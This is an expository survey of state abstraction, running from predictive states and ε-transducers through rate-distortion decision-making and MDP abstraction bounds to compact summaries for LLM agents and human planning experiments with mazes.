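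Such an observer can keep a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the history. Rosas and colleagues give the general rule for updating it after an action $a$ and an outcome $y$:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{s} P(y, s' \mid a, s)\, b_t(s).$$

For each new hidden state $s'$, the rule adds up the probabilities of reaching $s'$ and producing the outcome from each old state, weighted by the old belief in that state. Dividing by $Z$ makes the new beliefs sum to 1.

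A 1 shows that the source has just returned to A, so the belief assigns probability 1 to A. If a 0 follows, the source may have stayed in A or moved to B, each with probability 1/2. After a second 0, the unscaled weights are 1/4 for A and 1/2 for B, since the source could have just moved to B or already been there and stayed. Dividing by their sum of 3/4 gives probabilities of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B.

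In general, a run of $n$ zeros can come about in $n+1$ equally likely ways. The source may have stayed in A throughout, or it may have moved to B after any one of the $n$ zeros. The belief in B is therefore $n/(n+1)$, and because B emits a 1 half the time, the probability that the next digit is 1 is

$$\frac{n}{2(n+1)}.$$

For $n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$ this gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and 2/5, and the value keeps rising towards 1/2 as $n$ grows. No two values are equal, so each $n$ is a different predictive state, and a perfect predictor of this two-state world needs infinitely many states.

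Storing the predictive state takes far fewer bits than the number of states suggests. The source spends half its time in A and half in B, so the hidden state has an entropy of 1 bit. The predictive state has an entropy of about 2.71 bits, because long runs of zeros are rare. The observer also needs only one core test. The probability that the next digit is 1 is always half the belief in B, so it determines the whole belief, although it can take infinitely many values.

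Each $n$ has its own belief state here, but belief states can also contain more than prediction requires. If the source had a third hidden state that behaved exactly like B, an observer could divide the probability it gives B between the two states in many ways without changing its predictions. Belief states have still become the standard tool for planning under uncertainty, and researchers have also looked for them inside neural networks.

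### The AI in a vat

*AI in a vat*, by Rosas and colleagues, is named after the philosophical thought experiment about a brain that receives all its signals from a computer and can't tell that it has no body. An AI system tested in a simulated world likewise could never tell certain world models apart, so whoever builds the simulation can choose among them.

All these models share what the paper calls an interface, which gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions. The only restriction is that outcomes can't depend on actions the agent has not yet taken. A transducer is a machine that produces an interface. It has a memory state, takes in an action, then emits an outcome and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. MDPs and POMDPs are transducers, and so is the Funes-like model, which wastefully uses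 the complete history as its state.

The paper's example is a robot that can either move the top card of a deck to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and that can see only whether the top card is red or black. A full simulation would track the order of all the cards. The paper proposes to track only how many red and black cards the robot has seen since the last shuffle. These counts are enough to predict the next card on the first pass through the deck, but they aren't predictive states. Suppose the deck has two red and two black cards. The sequences "red, black" and "black, red" give the same counts, and after either one the third card is equally likely to be red or black. But if the robot keeps moving cards to the bottom, the fifth card it sees will be the first one again, which is red in one case and black in the other. The counts would be enough if the robot set each card aside after seeing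 it. For a 52-card deck with 26 cards of each colour, there would then be at most 729 states instead of about $8 \times 10^{67}$ orders.

A tester who already has a transducer can shrink it by bisimulation, which merges states that have the same joint probability of emitting each outcome and moving to each merged state. For example, suppose state C always emits 0 and state D always emits 1. State A emits 0 and moves to C, or emits 1 and moves to D, with equal probability. State B emits 0 and moves to D, or emits 1 and moves to C, also with equal probability. Both A and B emit each digit half the time and move to each of C and D half the time, but A produces 00 or 11 and B produces 01 or 10. The definition printed in the paper checks outcomes and moves separately, so it would allow A and B to be merged, although the proofs rely on the stricter joint condition.

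With the stricter condition, bisimulation never changes the interface. Applying it as far as possible to the complete-history model produces a transducer whose memory states are the predictive states. Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield named this transducer the ε-transducer, and *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes it as the minimal optimal model of how one process responds to another.

### When bisimulation misses the smallest model

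Applied to other models, bisimulation can stop too early. Ay and Löhr (2015), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, describe a world with five states and an agent that only watches:

| State | What the agent sees | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, evenly | 2 or 3, evenly |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 or 1, evenly | 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, evenly | 5 |

An agent that starts in state 1 or state 4 sees what looks like a series of fair coin tosses. Bisimulation merges states 4 and 5 but can't merge state 1 with them, because state 1 leads to states 2 and 3, which behave differently from state 4. This leaves four states, although a single state that produces fair coin tosses forever would be enough for a world that starts in state 1.

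Rosas and colleagues use linear algebra to explain the general problem. For each state, they list the probabilities of all the sequences it could produce. If one state's list is a weighted sum of the others, the model contains a redundancy that merging states may not remove. For example, state 4's list is half of state 2's plus half of state 3's. The number of non-redundant lists is a lower limit on the size of any transducer that reproduces the behaviour from every starting state. For some interfaces, no transducer is that small, and Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for finding one when it exists.

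A model can reach the limit if its weights may be negative. Suppose that at the start of each round a screen shows a robot which of two boxes contain a ball. The robot opens one box, and the next round begins with a new random arrangement. An ordinary transducer needs four states: both boxes full, only the left full, only the right full, and both empty. But the predictions for "both empty" equal those for "only left" plus those for "only right" minus those for "both full". The probability of finding a ball is $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$ in the left box and $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$ in the right. A model with only the other three states can therefore represent two empty boxes by giving "only left", "only right" and "both full" the weights 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 1 as probabilities do.

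The paper calls this kind of model a generalised transducer and cites proofs that a standard calculation can always reduce it to the smallest number of states. The model gives correct probabilities for everything the agent can observe. But a tester can't run it by drawing one state after another at random, because a probability can't be −1. If the agent did something dangerous, the tester would have no simulated sequence of events to inspect.

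### The smallest model an agent could use

The results are simpler for predictive models, whose states contain no information about future outcomes beyond what the history already gives. Belief states form a predictive model because the observer calculates them from the history. The hidden states A and B do not, because someone who learned that the source was in A would know that the next digit was 0, which an observer of the digits can know only immediately after a 1.

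Rosas and colleagues prove that merging all the bisimilar states of any predictive model gives the ε-transducer, up to a renaming of the states. This solves the problem with the five-state world. An agent that starts in state 1 and knows the rules is first certain of state 1, then divides its belief equally between states 2 and 3, and then is certain of state 4. Under each of these three beliefs, the agent predicts fair coin tosses from then on. Bisimulation merges the three beliefs into one state, although it could not merge the world's states 1 and 4.

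The theorem means that two perfect predictors must make the same distinctions between histories, even if they start from very different ideas of what produces their observations. A tester can use it to work out everything an agent of any design could learn through a given interface, though it does not show that a real agent will learn all of it.

The paper concludes that there is a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. Generalised transducers need the fewest states, but nobody can follow what happens inside them. The ε-transducer shows what an agent could know, but it may be far larger. The severity of the trade-off depends on what the tester wants to interpret. The model with states A and B is small, and an engineer can easily follow its transitions. It is a poor guide only to what the agent could know, because the agent can tell from the digits which state the source is in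 only immediately after a 1.

A tester who wants to trace a bad outcome back to its origins also needs a model that runs in reverse. Some worlds don't allow this. If each outcome repeats the agent's previous action, for example, then in reverse the outcome would come before the action that determines it, which the definition of an interface rules out. The tester can still calculate how likely each earlier state of the world was, given everything that followed. The paper also constructs a counterpart to Funes, "Sunef the prophet", a model that settles at the start what would happen under every possible sequence of actions, so all the randomness occurs before the agent acts.

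### The umwelt

The test used to sort histories into predictive states can also sort states of the world. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll held that each animal lives in its own *Umwelt*, the part of its surroundings that it can perceive and affect. For example, a bee can tell apart far fewer things in a meadow than a person studying the bee can.

Ay and Löhr define an agent's umwelt as the distinctions that remain after merging equivalent states of the world. Two states are equivalent for an agent if every fixed sequence of actions would lead to the same probabilities for its sensor readings from either starting point. The umwelt can include differences that the agent doesn't perceive immediately. For example, a locked door and an unlocked one may look the same, but the two states aren't equivalent if the agent can push the door.

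They reject a more symmetrical definition, which would work out separately what an agent can sense and what it can affect, then combine the two. Counting only what appears in both sets would leave an animal that watches but can't act with no umwelt. Counting whatever appears in either set would credit an agent that has no senses with distinctions that only an outsider could see. Their own definition gives an umwelt to the animal but not to the agent without senses. Under this definition, an agent's actions enlarge its umwelt only through what they allow it to sense.

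In the five-state world, states 1, 4 and 5 are the same for the agent. An outsider who knows the rules can see that state 1 leads somewhere different, but the agent could believe that state 1 behaves like state 4 and never observe anything that contradicted this. Ay and Löhr prove that, under some technical conditions, one can always rewrite the world's rules to use only the distinctions in the umwelt without changing any sensor readings. An agent's model can therefore predict its observations perfectly and still be wrong about how its world works.

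### Noise, irrelevant detail and actions never taken

Exact merging saves much less when observations are noisy. Suppose an observer watches the source that never emits two 1s in a row through a sensor that misreads one digit in a hundred. All 1,024 strings of ten readings are now possible, and each is a different predictive state. Because the last reading may be wrong, every earlier reading still slightly affects the prediction. Most of the differences are tiny. The 512 histories that end in 0 all give the next reading a probability between 0.495 and 0.5 of being 1. An observer who treated them as one state would never be wrong by more than 0.005 about that probability, but the definition of a predictive state requires the predictions to be identical.

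It also keeps predictions the agent doesn't need. Suppose the delivery robot can see the door perfectly and can also see a twelve-hour clock with a second hand. The clock has 43,200 positions and the door has two, which makes 86,400 predictive states, even if the robot only ever needs to know about the door. A television showing random static would add no predictive states, because one frame doesn't help predict the next, but if it showed a film the robot had seen before, it would add one for every distinguishable point in the film.

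Some of the detail concerns things the agent will never do. Baltieri and colleagues describe a world with a hidden bit and an agent with two actions. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, and the other leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets an unreliable reading of the bit. An agent that kept leaving the bit alone could collect any number of readings and grow more and more confident of its value, so the world has infinitely many predictive states. Now suppose the agent is a simple controller that always resets the bit after at most three readings. If each reading is right 80% of the time, the readings can justify only seven different degrees of confidence. A model restricted to what this controller will do therefore needs only finitely many states.

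The restricted model is smaller because it omits what would happen if the agent left the bit alone ten times in a row. This omission does no harm while the controller stays the same, but the model may be useless to an engineer considering changing the controller. Baltieri and colleagues warn that the same problem can arise when a system learns a compact model from records of one agent's behaviour. The system may have learned how that agent and its world behave together, but not how the world would respond to a different agent.

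## Choosing what to lose when capacity is limited

A predictive state keeps every distinction that affects a prediction, however slightly. An agent without enough memory to store them all must lose some accuracy, and it does best to drop the distinctions that matter least to its task. Identifying those distinctions requires a measure of how good the agent's results are and a penalty for the information it uses.

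In *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, Genewein and Braun (2013) argue that abstraction results from a lack of capacity. An agent that lacks the capacity to tell two situations apart responds to both in the same way, and so treats them as one. This differs from the usual view that abstraction is extra work because someone has to sort things into groups.

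### Putting a price on information

Suppose a doctor sees four infections equally often, two bacterial and two fungal. A drug made for one infection has a benefit of 1 against it and none against the other three. A broad antibacterial drug has a benefit of 0.8 against either bacterial infection and none against the fungal ones. A broad antifungal drug has the same benefit against either fungal infection and none against the bacterial ones.

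Always choosing the specific drug takes 2 bits of information about the patient, because the choice depends on which of four infections it is. Choosing the right broad drug takes 1 bit. Giving everyone the same broad drug takes no information and has an average benefit of 0.4, since it helps half the patients. (Giving everyone the same specific drug would be worse, with an average of 0.25.) If each bit has a price, in the same units as the benefit, the best of these three policies depends on the price:

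| Policy | Benefit | Bits | Net at 0.1 per bit | Net at 0.3 per bit | Net at 0.5 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific drug | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Right broad drug | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Same broad drug for all | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Prescribing the specific drug is best when the penalty per bit of information is below 0.2, because the second bit adds 0.2 of benefit. Prescribing the right broad drug is best between 0.2 and 0.4, and giving every patient the same drug is best above 0.4. As the penalty rises, the doctor first stops distinguishing infections within each pair and then stops distinguishing the pairs.

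In the general problem, the agent can also choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the situation. Let $U(s,a)$ be the benefit of action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $1/\beta$ be the price of information. The agent chooses its probabilities $p(a \mid s)$ to maximise

$$\sum_{s,a} p(s)\,p(a \mid s)\,U(s,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,I(S;A),$$

which is the expected benefit minus the price times the mutual information between situation and action. The solution is

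$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,p(a)\,e^{\beta U(s,a)}.$$

Here $p(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ over all situations, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. You can think of $p(a)$ as the agent's habits, which it adjusts in each situation to favour the more useful actions.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the agent moves a little probability from one action to another in situation $s$. The benefit changes in proportion to the difference in $U$, and the cost of information changes in proportion to the difference in $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p(a \mid s)}{p(a)}$. Under the best policy no such move helps, so

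$$U(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p(a \mid s)}{p(a)}$$

must be the same for every action the agent uses in that situation. Solving for $p(a \mid s)$ gives the formula.

As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the penalty for using information vanishes and the agent takes the best action in every situation. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the exponential goes to 1, so $p(a \mid s)$ approaches $p(a)$ and the agent acts the same way in every situation. It will still favour actions that do well on average.

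The formula also shows that the doctor can do better than any of the three policies in the table. If each bit of information used subtracts 0.4 from the benefit (a $\beta$ of about 1.73 with natural logarithms), the best policy gives the right broad drug to four patients in five and the wrong one to the fifth. Because it allows some errors, this policy needs only 0.28 bits, much less than a diagnosis that is never wrong. Its average benefit is 0.64 and its net result is 0.53, compared with 0.4 for either broad-drug policy in the table.

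### Sudden changes of level

Gradually raising the penalty per bit of information can abruptly change the best level of description. In an example from Genewein and Braun, an agent faces two equally likely tasks. Each task has a specialised action that earns 1 in that task and 0 in the other, and a compromise action earns 0.7 in both. When the penalty is low, the agent uses only the specialised actions. As the penalty rises, it chooses the wrong one more often. Once the penalty reaches about 0.38 per bit, the agent always chooses the compromise, and its information use drops from about 0.42 bits to zero.

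In another example, the agent merges two tasks without losing any reward. It colours cells on a three-by-three grid. The first task rewards it for each coloured cell, as long as one row and one column stay white, so the best patterns have four coloured cells and there are nine of them. The second task gives the same top reward for any pattern with four coloured cells, of which there are 126. Even when the penalty for using information is small, the agent uses the nine patterns from the first task in both. The other 117 would bring no more reward, and using them would make its actions depend on which task it had. A third task favours patterns with eight coloured cells, and the agent treats it separately until the penalty becomes large.

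The mathematics comes from rate-distortion theory, Shannon's theory of how far one can compress a message if the receiver will accept some errors. For any level of expected benefit, an agent needs a minimum number of bits to reach it. Economists call the same idea rational inattention, for which Genewein and Braun cite a 2003 paper by Christopher Sims. A shopper who ignores small changes in the price of milk may be behaving sensibly, because the attention needed to notice them is more useful elsewhere.

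Mutual information measures how closely actions depend on situations, which is only part of what makes a decision hard. The answer to whether a 1,000-digit number is prime contains at most one bit of information, but finding it may take a great deal of calculation. In a theory that measures difficulty only in bits, this is no harder than deciding whether the number is even.

### Merging states when actions have consequences

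The doctor's choice affects only the present patient, but in a Markov decision process an action also affects which states the agent will face later. Merging two states can therefore distort the agent's plans far beyond those two. Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, has a detailed theory of when states can be merged safely.

The theory usually multiplies the value of a reward by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The optimal value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman brought earlier proposals together into five criteria for merging states, each at least as permissive as the one before. Walsh, Li and Littman summarise what each criterion guarantees in *Transferring State Abstractions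 Between MDPs*. The last column of the table concerns Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent improves its estimates of $Q^*$ by trial and error.

| What merged states must share | Is the best plan for the merged states optimal? | Does Q-learning find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions to merged states | Yes | Yes |
| Values of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
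| Optimal values of every action | Yes | Yes |
| Best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may never settle |
| Best action only | Not always | Not always |

The first criterion is a form of bisimulation in which states must give the same rewards but need not look the same. If neither the delivery robot's reward nor the door depends on the time, the robot can merge all the clock positions and keep two states instead of 86,400.

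Walsh and colleagues use a small grid world to show how much the other criteria can reduce the number of states. The agent has a position, a colour number and a counter, and the last two each have $d$ possible values. It can raise either number, but this only reduces its reward, and raising the colour number reduces it more when that number is already high. A description that preserves the optimal value of every action must include the colour number, because it determines how much reward the agent would lose by raising it. A description that preserves only the best action and its value needs just the position, since raising the colour number is never the best action. If $d$ is 100, each position has 10,000 states in the full description, 100 under the first of these criteria and one under the second.

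### When the best action is not enough

An agent can need to know more than the best action in each state, even though that action is all it will ever take. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give an example that works in the same way as the following story. A courier chooses between two first jobs. Job A pays nothing and leaves her in a rich street, where she earns 3 whether she turns left or right. Job B pays 1 and leaves her in a poor street, where she earns nothing on the left and 1 on the right. She should choose A, for a total of 3, because B brings her at most 2.

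Turning right is a best action in both streets, so a description that keeps only best actions can merge the streets. The two jobs then seem to lead to the same place, and B pays 1 more. A courier who learns from this description will choose B, however much experience she has. The merged description can still express the best policy, "take A, then turn right", but she can't discover that policy from it because it omits the fact that the rich street is worth more. Jong and Stone credit the point to the computer scientist Andrew McCallum.

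Their remedy is to use a risky abstraction only inside a temporary routine, which the agent can choose or decline like any other action. In their main example, a taxi must collect a passenger and take her to her destination. Until the taxi picks her up, her destination affects how long the whole trip takes but not which way to drive. Ignoring the destination during that stage reduces the number of states from 500 to 200. If the routine works badly somewhere, the agent learns not to use it there, because it still has the full description when it decides whether to use the routine.

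### Bounds for states that are nearly alike

In most realistic worlds, no two states have exactly the same values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allow merging when the optimal values of two states differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent follows the best plan for the merged states, then from any starting state it loses at most

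$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with acting optimally in the original world.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 2. The return is at most $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, so differences of 0.01 could reduce it by up to a fifth of the maximum. The proof's three steps show how such a small difference can grow. First, the values calculated for the merged states differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.1. Second, an agent that picks the action with the highest calculated value may overrate that action by 0.1 and underrate the best one by 0.1, so it can lose 0.2 in a single choice. Third, the agent may make such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the loss by another $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10.

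Most of this possible loss comes from planning with a coarse model. If someone who knew the true values picked one state from each group and told the agent to use that state's best action throughout the group, each choice would lose at most $2\varepsilon$, or 0.02, and the total loss would be at most 0.2. As with the courier, the coarse description can represent a much better policy than the agent is guaranteed to find by planning with it.

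The bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ reaches $(1-\gamma)/2$. This threshold is 0.05 for $\gamma = 0.9$, but only 0.005 for $\gamma = 0.99$, which gives the distant future more weight. Merging states with similar rewards and transitions has a weaker bound, because small errors in many transition probabilities can add up. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, reports a later improvement to that bound. With 100 merged states and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$, the improved bound is still about 180, although the largest possible loss is 10. These are worst cases, and an agent may lose much less in practice.

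Deciding which states to group is also difficult, because state 1 can be within $\varepsilon$ of state 2, and state 2 within $\varepsilon$ of state 3, while states 1 and 3 are more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Abel rounds every value up to a multiple of some width $d$ and merges the states whose rounded values agree. The same bound applies, with $d$ in place of $\varepsilon$. However, two almost identical states can end up in different groups if their values fall on either side of a rounding boundary.

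### Learning the level

The bounds assume that someone knows the values or the model. An agent that has to learn them has another reason to prefer a coarse description, because a fine one leaves it with too little data about each state. If the delivery robot has pushed the door 1,000 times, it may have 500 examples for each of the door's two positions, but none for nearly all of the 86,400 combinations of door and clock. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) presents a statistical test for choosing the level that suits the amount of data. The method has a finite-sample guarantee if the candidate abstractions meet certain assumptions.

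The best level may therefore change as the agent learns. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives a rule for when to move to a finer one. Rosas, who also led the work on the AI in a vat, proves that the error in an agent's estimates of value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\bigl[\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}\bigr].$$

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem. The abstraction error measures how much the merged states differ in their rewards and in where their actions lead. The rule is to start with a coarse description and refine it once the learning error is smaller than the abstraction error.

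Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the abstraction error is 0.05. When the learning error is 0.5, the bound is 5.5, and practice can lower it a lot. Once the learning error falls to 0.05, the bound is 1, and even perfect learning would lower it only to 0.5. From then on, a finer description can lower the bound more than further practice can.

Rosas builds the sequence of descriptions with rate-distortion theory, penalising information about states and information about actions separately. This lets an agent merge actions that play the same role in different states. For example, "move the free leg forward" is a command to the right leg when a walker is standing on its left leg, and to the left leg when it is standing on its right. A method that merges only states can't treat these two commands as the same action. Rosas found near-optimal performance with heavy compression, but only in problems small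 enough to list every state in a table. Measuring the abstraction error exactly often takes a lot of computation, so the method minimises an average version of it.

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, study agents that use a large language model (LLM) to choose their actions. Such an agent usually rereads its whole history before every step, much as AIXI conditions on everything it has seen. Chittepu and colleagues replace the history with a short summary. After each step, a small program updates the summary with the latest action and observation, and the agent discards the original text.

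To find good programs, they have a language model propose and recombine candidates, then test each one by running the agent with it. They score a program by the agent's success minus a penalty for the amount of text it has to read, which has the same form as the doctor's problem. They also require the agent to succeed nearly as often as it did with the full history. The agent may take different actions, since a task may have several good solutions, and this freedom allows shorter summaries. The courier's mistake is less of a danger here because nobody plans with the summary's own model of the world, and a summary that leads the agent to bad choices does badly in the tests.

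The programs reduced the text the agent read by up to 71% in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and by up to 57% in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. Over ten families of tasks, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3), so a small loss remains possible. Engineers can also read the programs to check what the agent keeps. ACON, a 2025 system that Chittepu and colleagues discuss, learns written guidelines for compression from the agent's successes and failures. Both approaches fit the summary to particular agents and tasks, and Chittepu and colleagues don't claim to have found the shortest possible summary.

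### The regress objection

All these methods take work to find a good level of description, and that is a problem for the claim that a bounded reasoner should choose its level well. The objection runs as follows:

1. A bounded reasoner should use the level of description that offers the best balance of benefit and cost.
2. Finding that level takes computation.
3. The computation needs its own description of the problem, covering the candidate levels, what they cost and what they are good for.
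4. A bounded reasoner should choose this second description in the same way as the first.
5. Every choice of level therefore requires an earlier one, and a reasoner with limited time can never begin.

There is good evidence that finding the right level takes a lot of computation. Abel cites a proof by Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour that finding the abstraction with the greatest compression is NP-hard, which means that no fast method is likely to work in every case. He also notes that merging states exactly often requires solving the task first, so the merging comes too late to help solve it. Jong and Stone discovered that the taxi could ignore the destination by analysing 25 separate runs of learning, each about 75,000 steps long, although one run would have been enough to learn the task itself.

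Genewein and Braun's formula has the same problem. An agent that calculated it directly would need to know the benefit of every action in its present situation, and could then just pick the best one. It would also need to know the habits $p(a)$, and Genewein and Braun acknowledge that their framework leaves out the effort of finding them.

Nothing guarantees that each choice in an endless series takes less time than the one it prepares for. The total time would be finite if each choice took half as long as the one it prepares for, but in the taxi example the choice of level took 25 times as long as the task. This time matters because, on Abel's account, a good abstraction must be easy to find, make decisions faster, and still allow nearly optimal behaviour. The regress objection concerns agents that need all three. Any two are trivial to achieve together. Keeping the full description is easy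 and loses nothing, merging everything into one state is easy and makes decisions fast, and solving the task first allows states to be merged afterwards without loss.

### Paying once and using the result many times

Walsh and colleagues accept that discovering an abstraction can take a "daunting" amount of time, but argue that the agent can reuse it. Their method solves several sample tasks and keeps for later tasks every variable that mattered in at least one of them. Suppose the taxi's abstraction saved half of the 75,000 steps in each new task. After 50 tasks, it would have saved as many steps as the 25 runs took. Chittepu and colleagues also do their search in advance, and their finished programs update the summary without further calls to a language model.

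Reusing an abstraction works only if later tasks resemble earlier ones. Walsh and colleagues warn that the chosen variables may be insufficient if there were few sample tasks or if the new task is unusual. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, another paper from Abel's doctoral work, offers abstractions with guarantees over a distribution of tasks, but an agent still has to judge whether the current task comes from that distribution. Reuse makes the effort of choosing a level manageable, but it doesn't stop the regress, because someone had to decide how to search for the abstraction and when to stop.

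### Using a rule without choosing it

A rule of thumb can stop the regress, because an agent can follow it without first working out whether it is the best rule. For example, "Ignore anything that hasn't affected your reward in the last thousand steps" takes little thought to apply. Rosas's rule only requires comparing two numbers, though the abstraction error may be hard to estimate. Relying on such a rule means rejecting the premise that an agent should choose its second description as carefully as its first.

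The weakness of this reply is that the rule may be a bad one. A robot that has learned to ignore the clock won't be able to predict when the doors will be locked if the building starts locking them at six. If the rule usually works, the explanation might be that the agent's designers, its training or its evolution selected it. None of these has to do the reasoning that the objection describes. Training, for example, can test many rules and keep the ones that did well, without a theory of which rules are worth trying.

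### Optimality as a standard for the analyst

The last reply is that the formulas describe a good choice of level but don't require the agent to calculate it. An economist can prove that a shopper's inattention is optimal even if the shopper has never thought about it. The analyst does the demanding calculation, and does it only once.

Genewein and Braun mention a procedure that makes this more concrete. An agent can draw an action from its habits, then either accept it or draw again, with a higher chance of accepting more useful actions. The doctor whose penalty is 0.4 per bit could start by picking one of the two broad drugs at random. If it suits the infection, she gives it. If it doesn't, she gives it anyway one time in four, and otherwise draws again. She gives the right drug to exactly four patients in five, after an average of 1.6 draws, and doesn't need to know about mutual information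 or calculate $Z(s)$.

This is the strongest of the three replies, because it rejects the assumption that a reasoner must work out the best level before using it. The objection still applies to anyone who offers the formulas as instructions, since an agent that tried to follow them at every step might never act. The reply also narrows the theory's claim, because a policy that is optimal for the resources an analyst has counted can be wasteful once the resources needed to acquire good habits are included.

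An analyst who can freely choose the model's penalty for using information can also excuse too many errors. If a doctor gives the wrong broad drug to one patient in five, some penalty makes that rate optimal, and another would do the same for one in three. To test whether the doctor is using her capacity well, the analyst has to estimate the penalty from one set of cases and then use it to predict her choices in another.

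## How people simplify a task, and what their reports leave out

Psychologists have used mazes to test how well people choose a level of description. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) start from Borges's story of a map that is useless because it is as large as the territory it shows. In their theory, value-guided construal, they argue that a person planning a route makes an outer choice about which parts of the task to represent. The resulting representation is called a construal, and the person then makes an inner choice about which plan to follow given that construal.

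A plan can look good within a construal and still fail in the real world. Suppose you are dragging a coffee table across a living room, and your construal includes the table but not the couch behind you. The plan seems easy until you back into the couch. Ho and colleagues therefore judge a construal by how well its plan works in the full task, and subtract a cost for each item represented:

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|.$$

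Here $c$ is the set of items in the construal and $|c|$ is its size. $\pi_c$ is the best plan for a world containing only those items, and $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan does in the real world. VOR stands for "value of representation".

Suppose a room contains a wall and two other obstacles. Someone who takes the wall into account can reach the door in 10 steps, but someone who ignores it heads for a gap that the wall blocks and needs 14. The other two obstacles don't affect the route.

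| Items represented | Steps walked | Cost of items | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0 | −14 |
| The wall | 10 | 1 | −11 |
| The wall and both other obstacles | 10 | 3 | −13 |
| Only the other two obstacles | 14 | 2 | −16 |

The best construal contains only the wall. If the penalty for representing an item were more than 4 steps, it would be better to ignore the wall too and take the longer walk.

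The doctor in the previous section faced a similar trade-off, but with a penalty on bits instead of items. Ho and colleagues set their penalty at one step per obstacle and registered their predictions in advance, so they couldn't adjust the penalty afterwards to fit people's errors. For each maze with seven obstacles, their program planned a route with each of the 128 possible sets of obstacles, then calculated how likely each obstacle was to be in a good construal. People are very unlikely to do this, since planning once with all seven obstacles would be much quicker, so the calculation is only a standard for judging people's construals.

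### What people remember of a maze

In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a circle through twelve mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Every maze had the same black cross in the middle and seven blue obstacles whose positions changed from maze to maze. After each maze, the participants saw it again with the obstacles highlighted one at a time, and rated how aware of each one they had been at any point.

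Ho and colleagues sorted the mazes' 84 obstacles by whether the model gave them more than an even chance of being in the construal, and again by whether their average awareness rating was above the middle of the scale. The two sortings agreed much more often than chance would explain (χ² = 23.03). The effect size, $w$, was 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. That is a strong relation for a model whose penalty for including an obstacle can't be adjusted, but the two sortings still disagreed on many obstacles.

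People may also notice whatever is close to their path, which is often what matters for the route. To separate the effect of closeness from that of relevance, Ho and colleagues designed four mazes with obstacles that were far from the best route but still affected which route was best, as a wall across a short cut would. The obstacles vanished at the first step, so the 78 participants had to plan their route in advance. Afterwards they saw two obstacles and had to say which had been in the maze. The model predicted both how often they were right and how confident they were.

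Ho and colleagues compared their model, value-guided construal, with ten rival predictors, including distances and two methods of searching through possible moves. They put all the predictors into one statistical analysis and removed each in turn to see how much worse the fit became, measured by AIC, a standard score on which lower is better. For awareness in the first experiment, the most important predictor was the distance from the obstacle to the path. Removing it raised AIC by 1,080 points, compared with 499 for value-guided construal. For accuracy in the recall study, removing value-guided construal raised AIC by 112 points, and removing any other predictor raised it by at most 6. Nearness explains much of what people say they noticed, but very little of what they remembered from mazes in which an obstacle's nearness didn't match its relevance.

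Ho and colleagues ran two control experiments to test whether people would form the same memories of a maze by looking at it or walking through it, without planning. In one, new participants looked at the same patterns for as long as the original participants had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. In the other, participants followed a trail of breadcrumbs along a route that an original participant had taken. The model still predicted the planners' answers after the researchers controlled for the answers of both groups. But for awareness ratings, its coefficient fell from 0.175 to 0.054, which suggests that looking and walking account for a large part of the pattern in those ratings.

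Another version measured planning as it happened by hiding the obstacles until the participant moved the mouse over them. The model predicted which obstacles people uncovered and for how long. Together, the experiments are good evidence that people represent relevant obstacles more than irrelevant ones. They are weaker evidence that people strike the best possible balance, because a simpler process can produce behaviour that correlates with a model of that balance.

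### Adding obstacles as they come up

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose such a process in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*. Their planner starts with only the goal, its own position and the central cross. It simulates following a route and checks each next step against the visible maze. When an obstacle blocks the route, the planner adds it to the construal and plans again from there. It gradually forgets obstacles that it hasn't needed for a while. The planner doesn't have to compare construals in advance, because it builds one from the obstacles it meets during the simulation.

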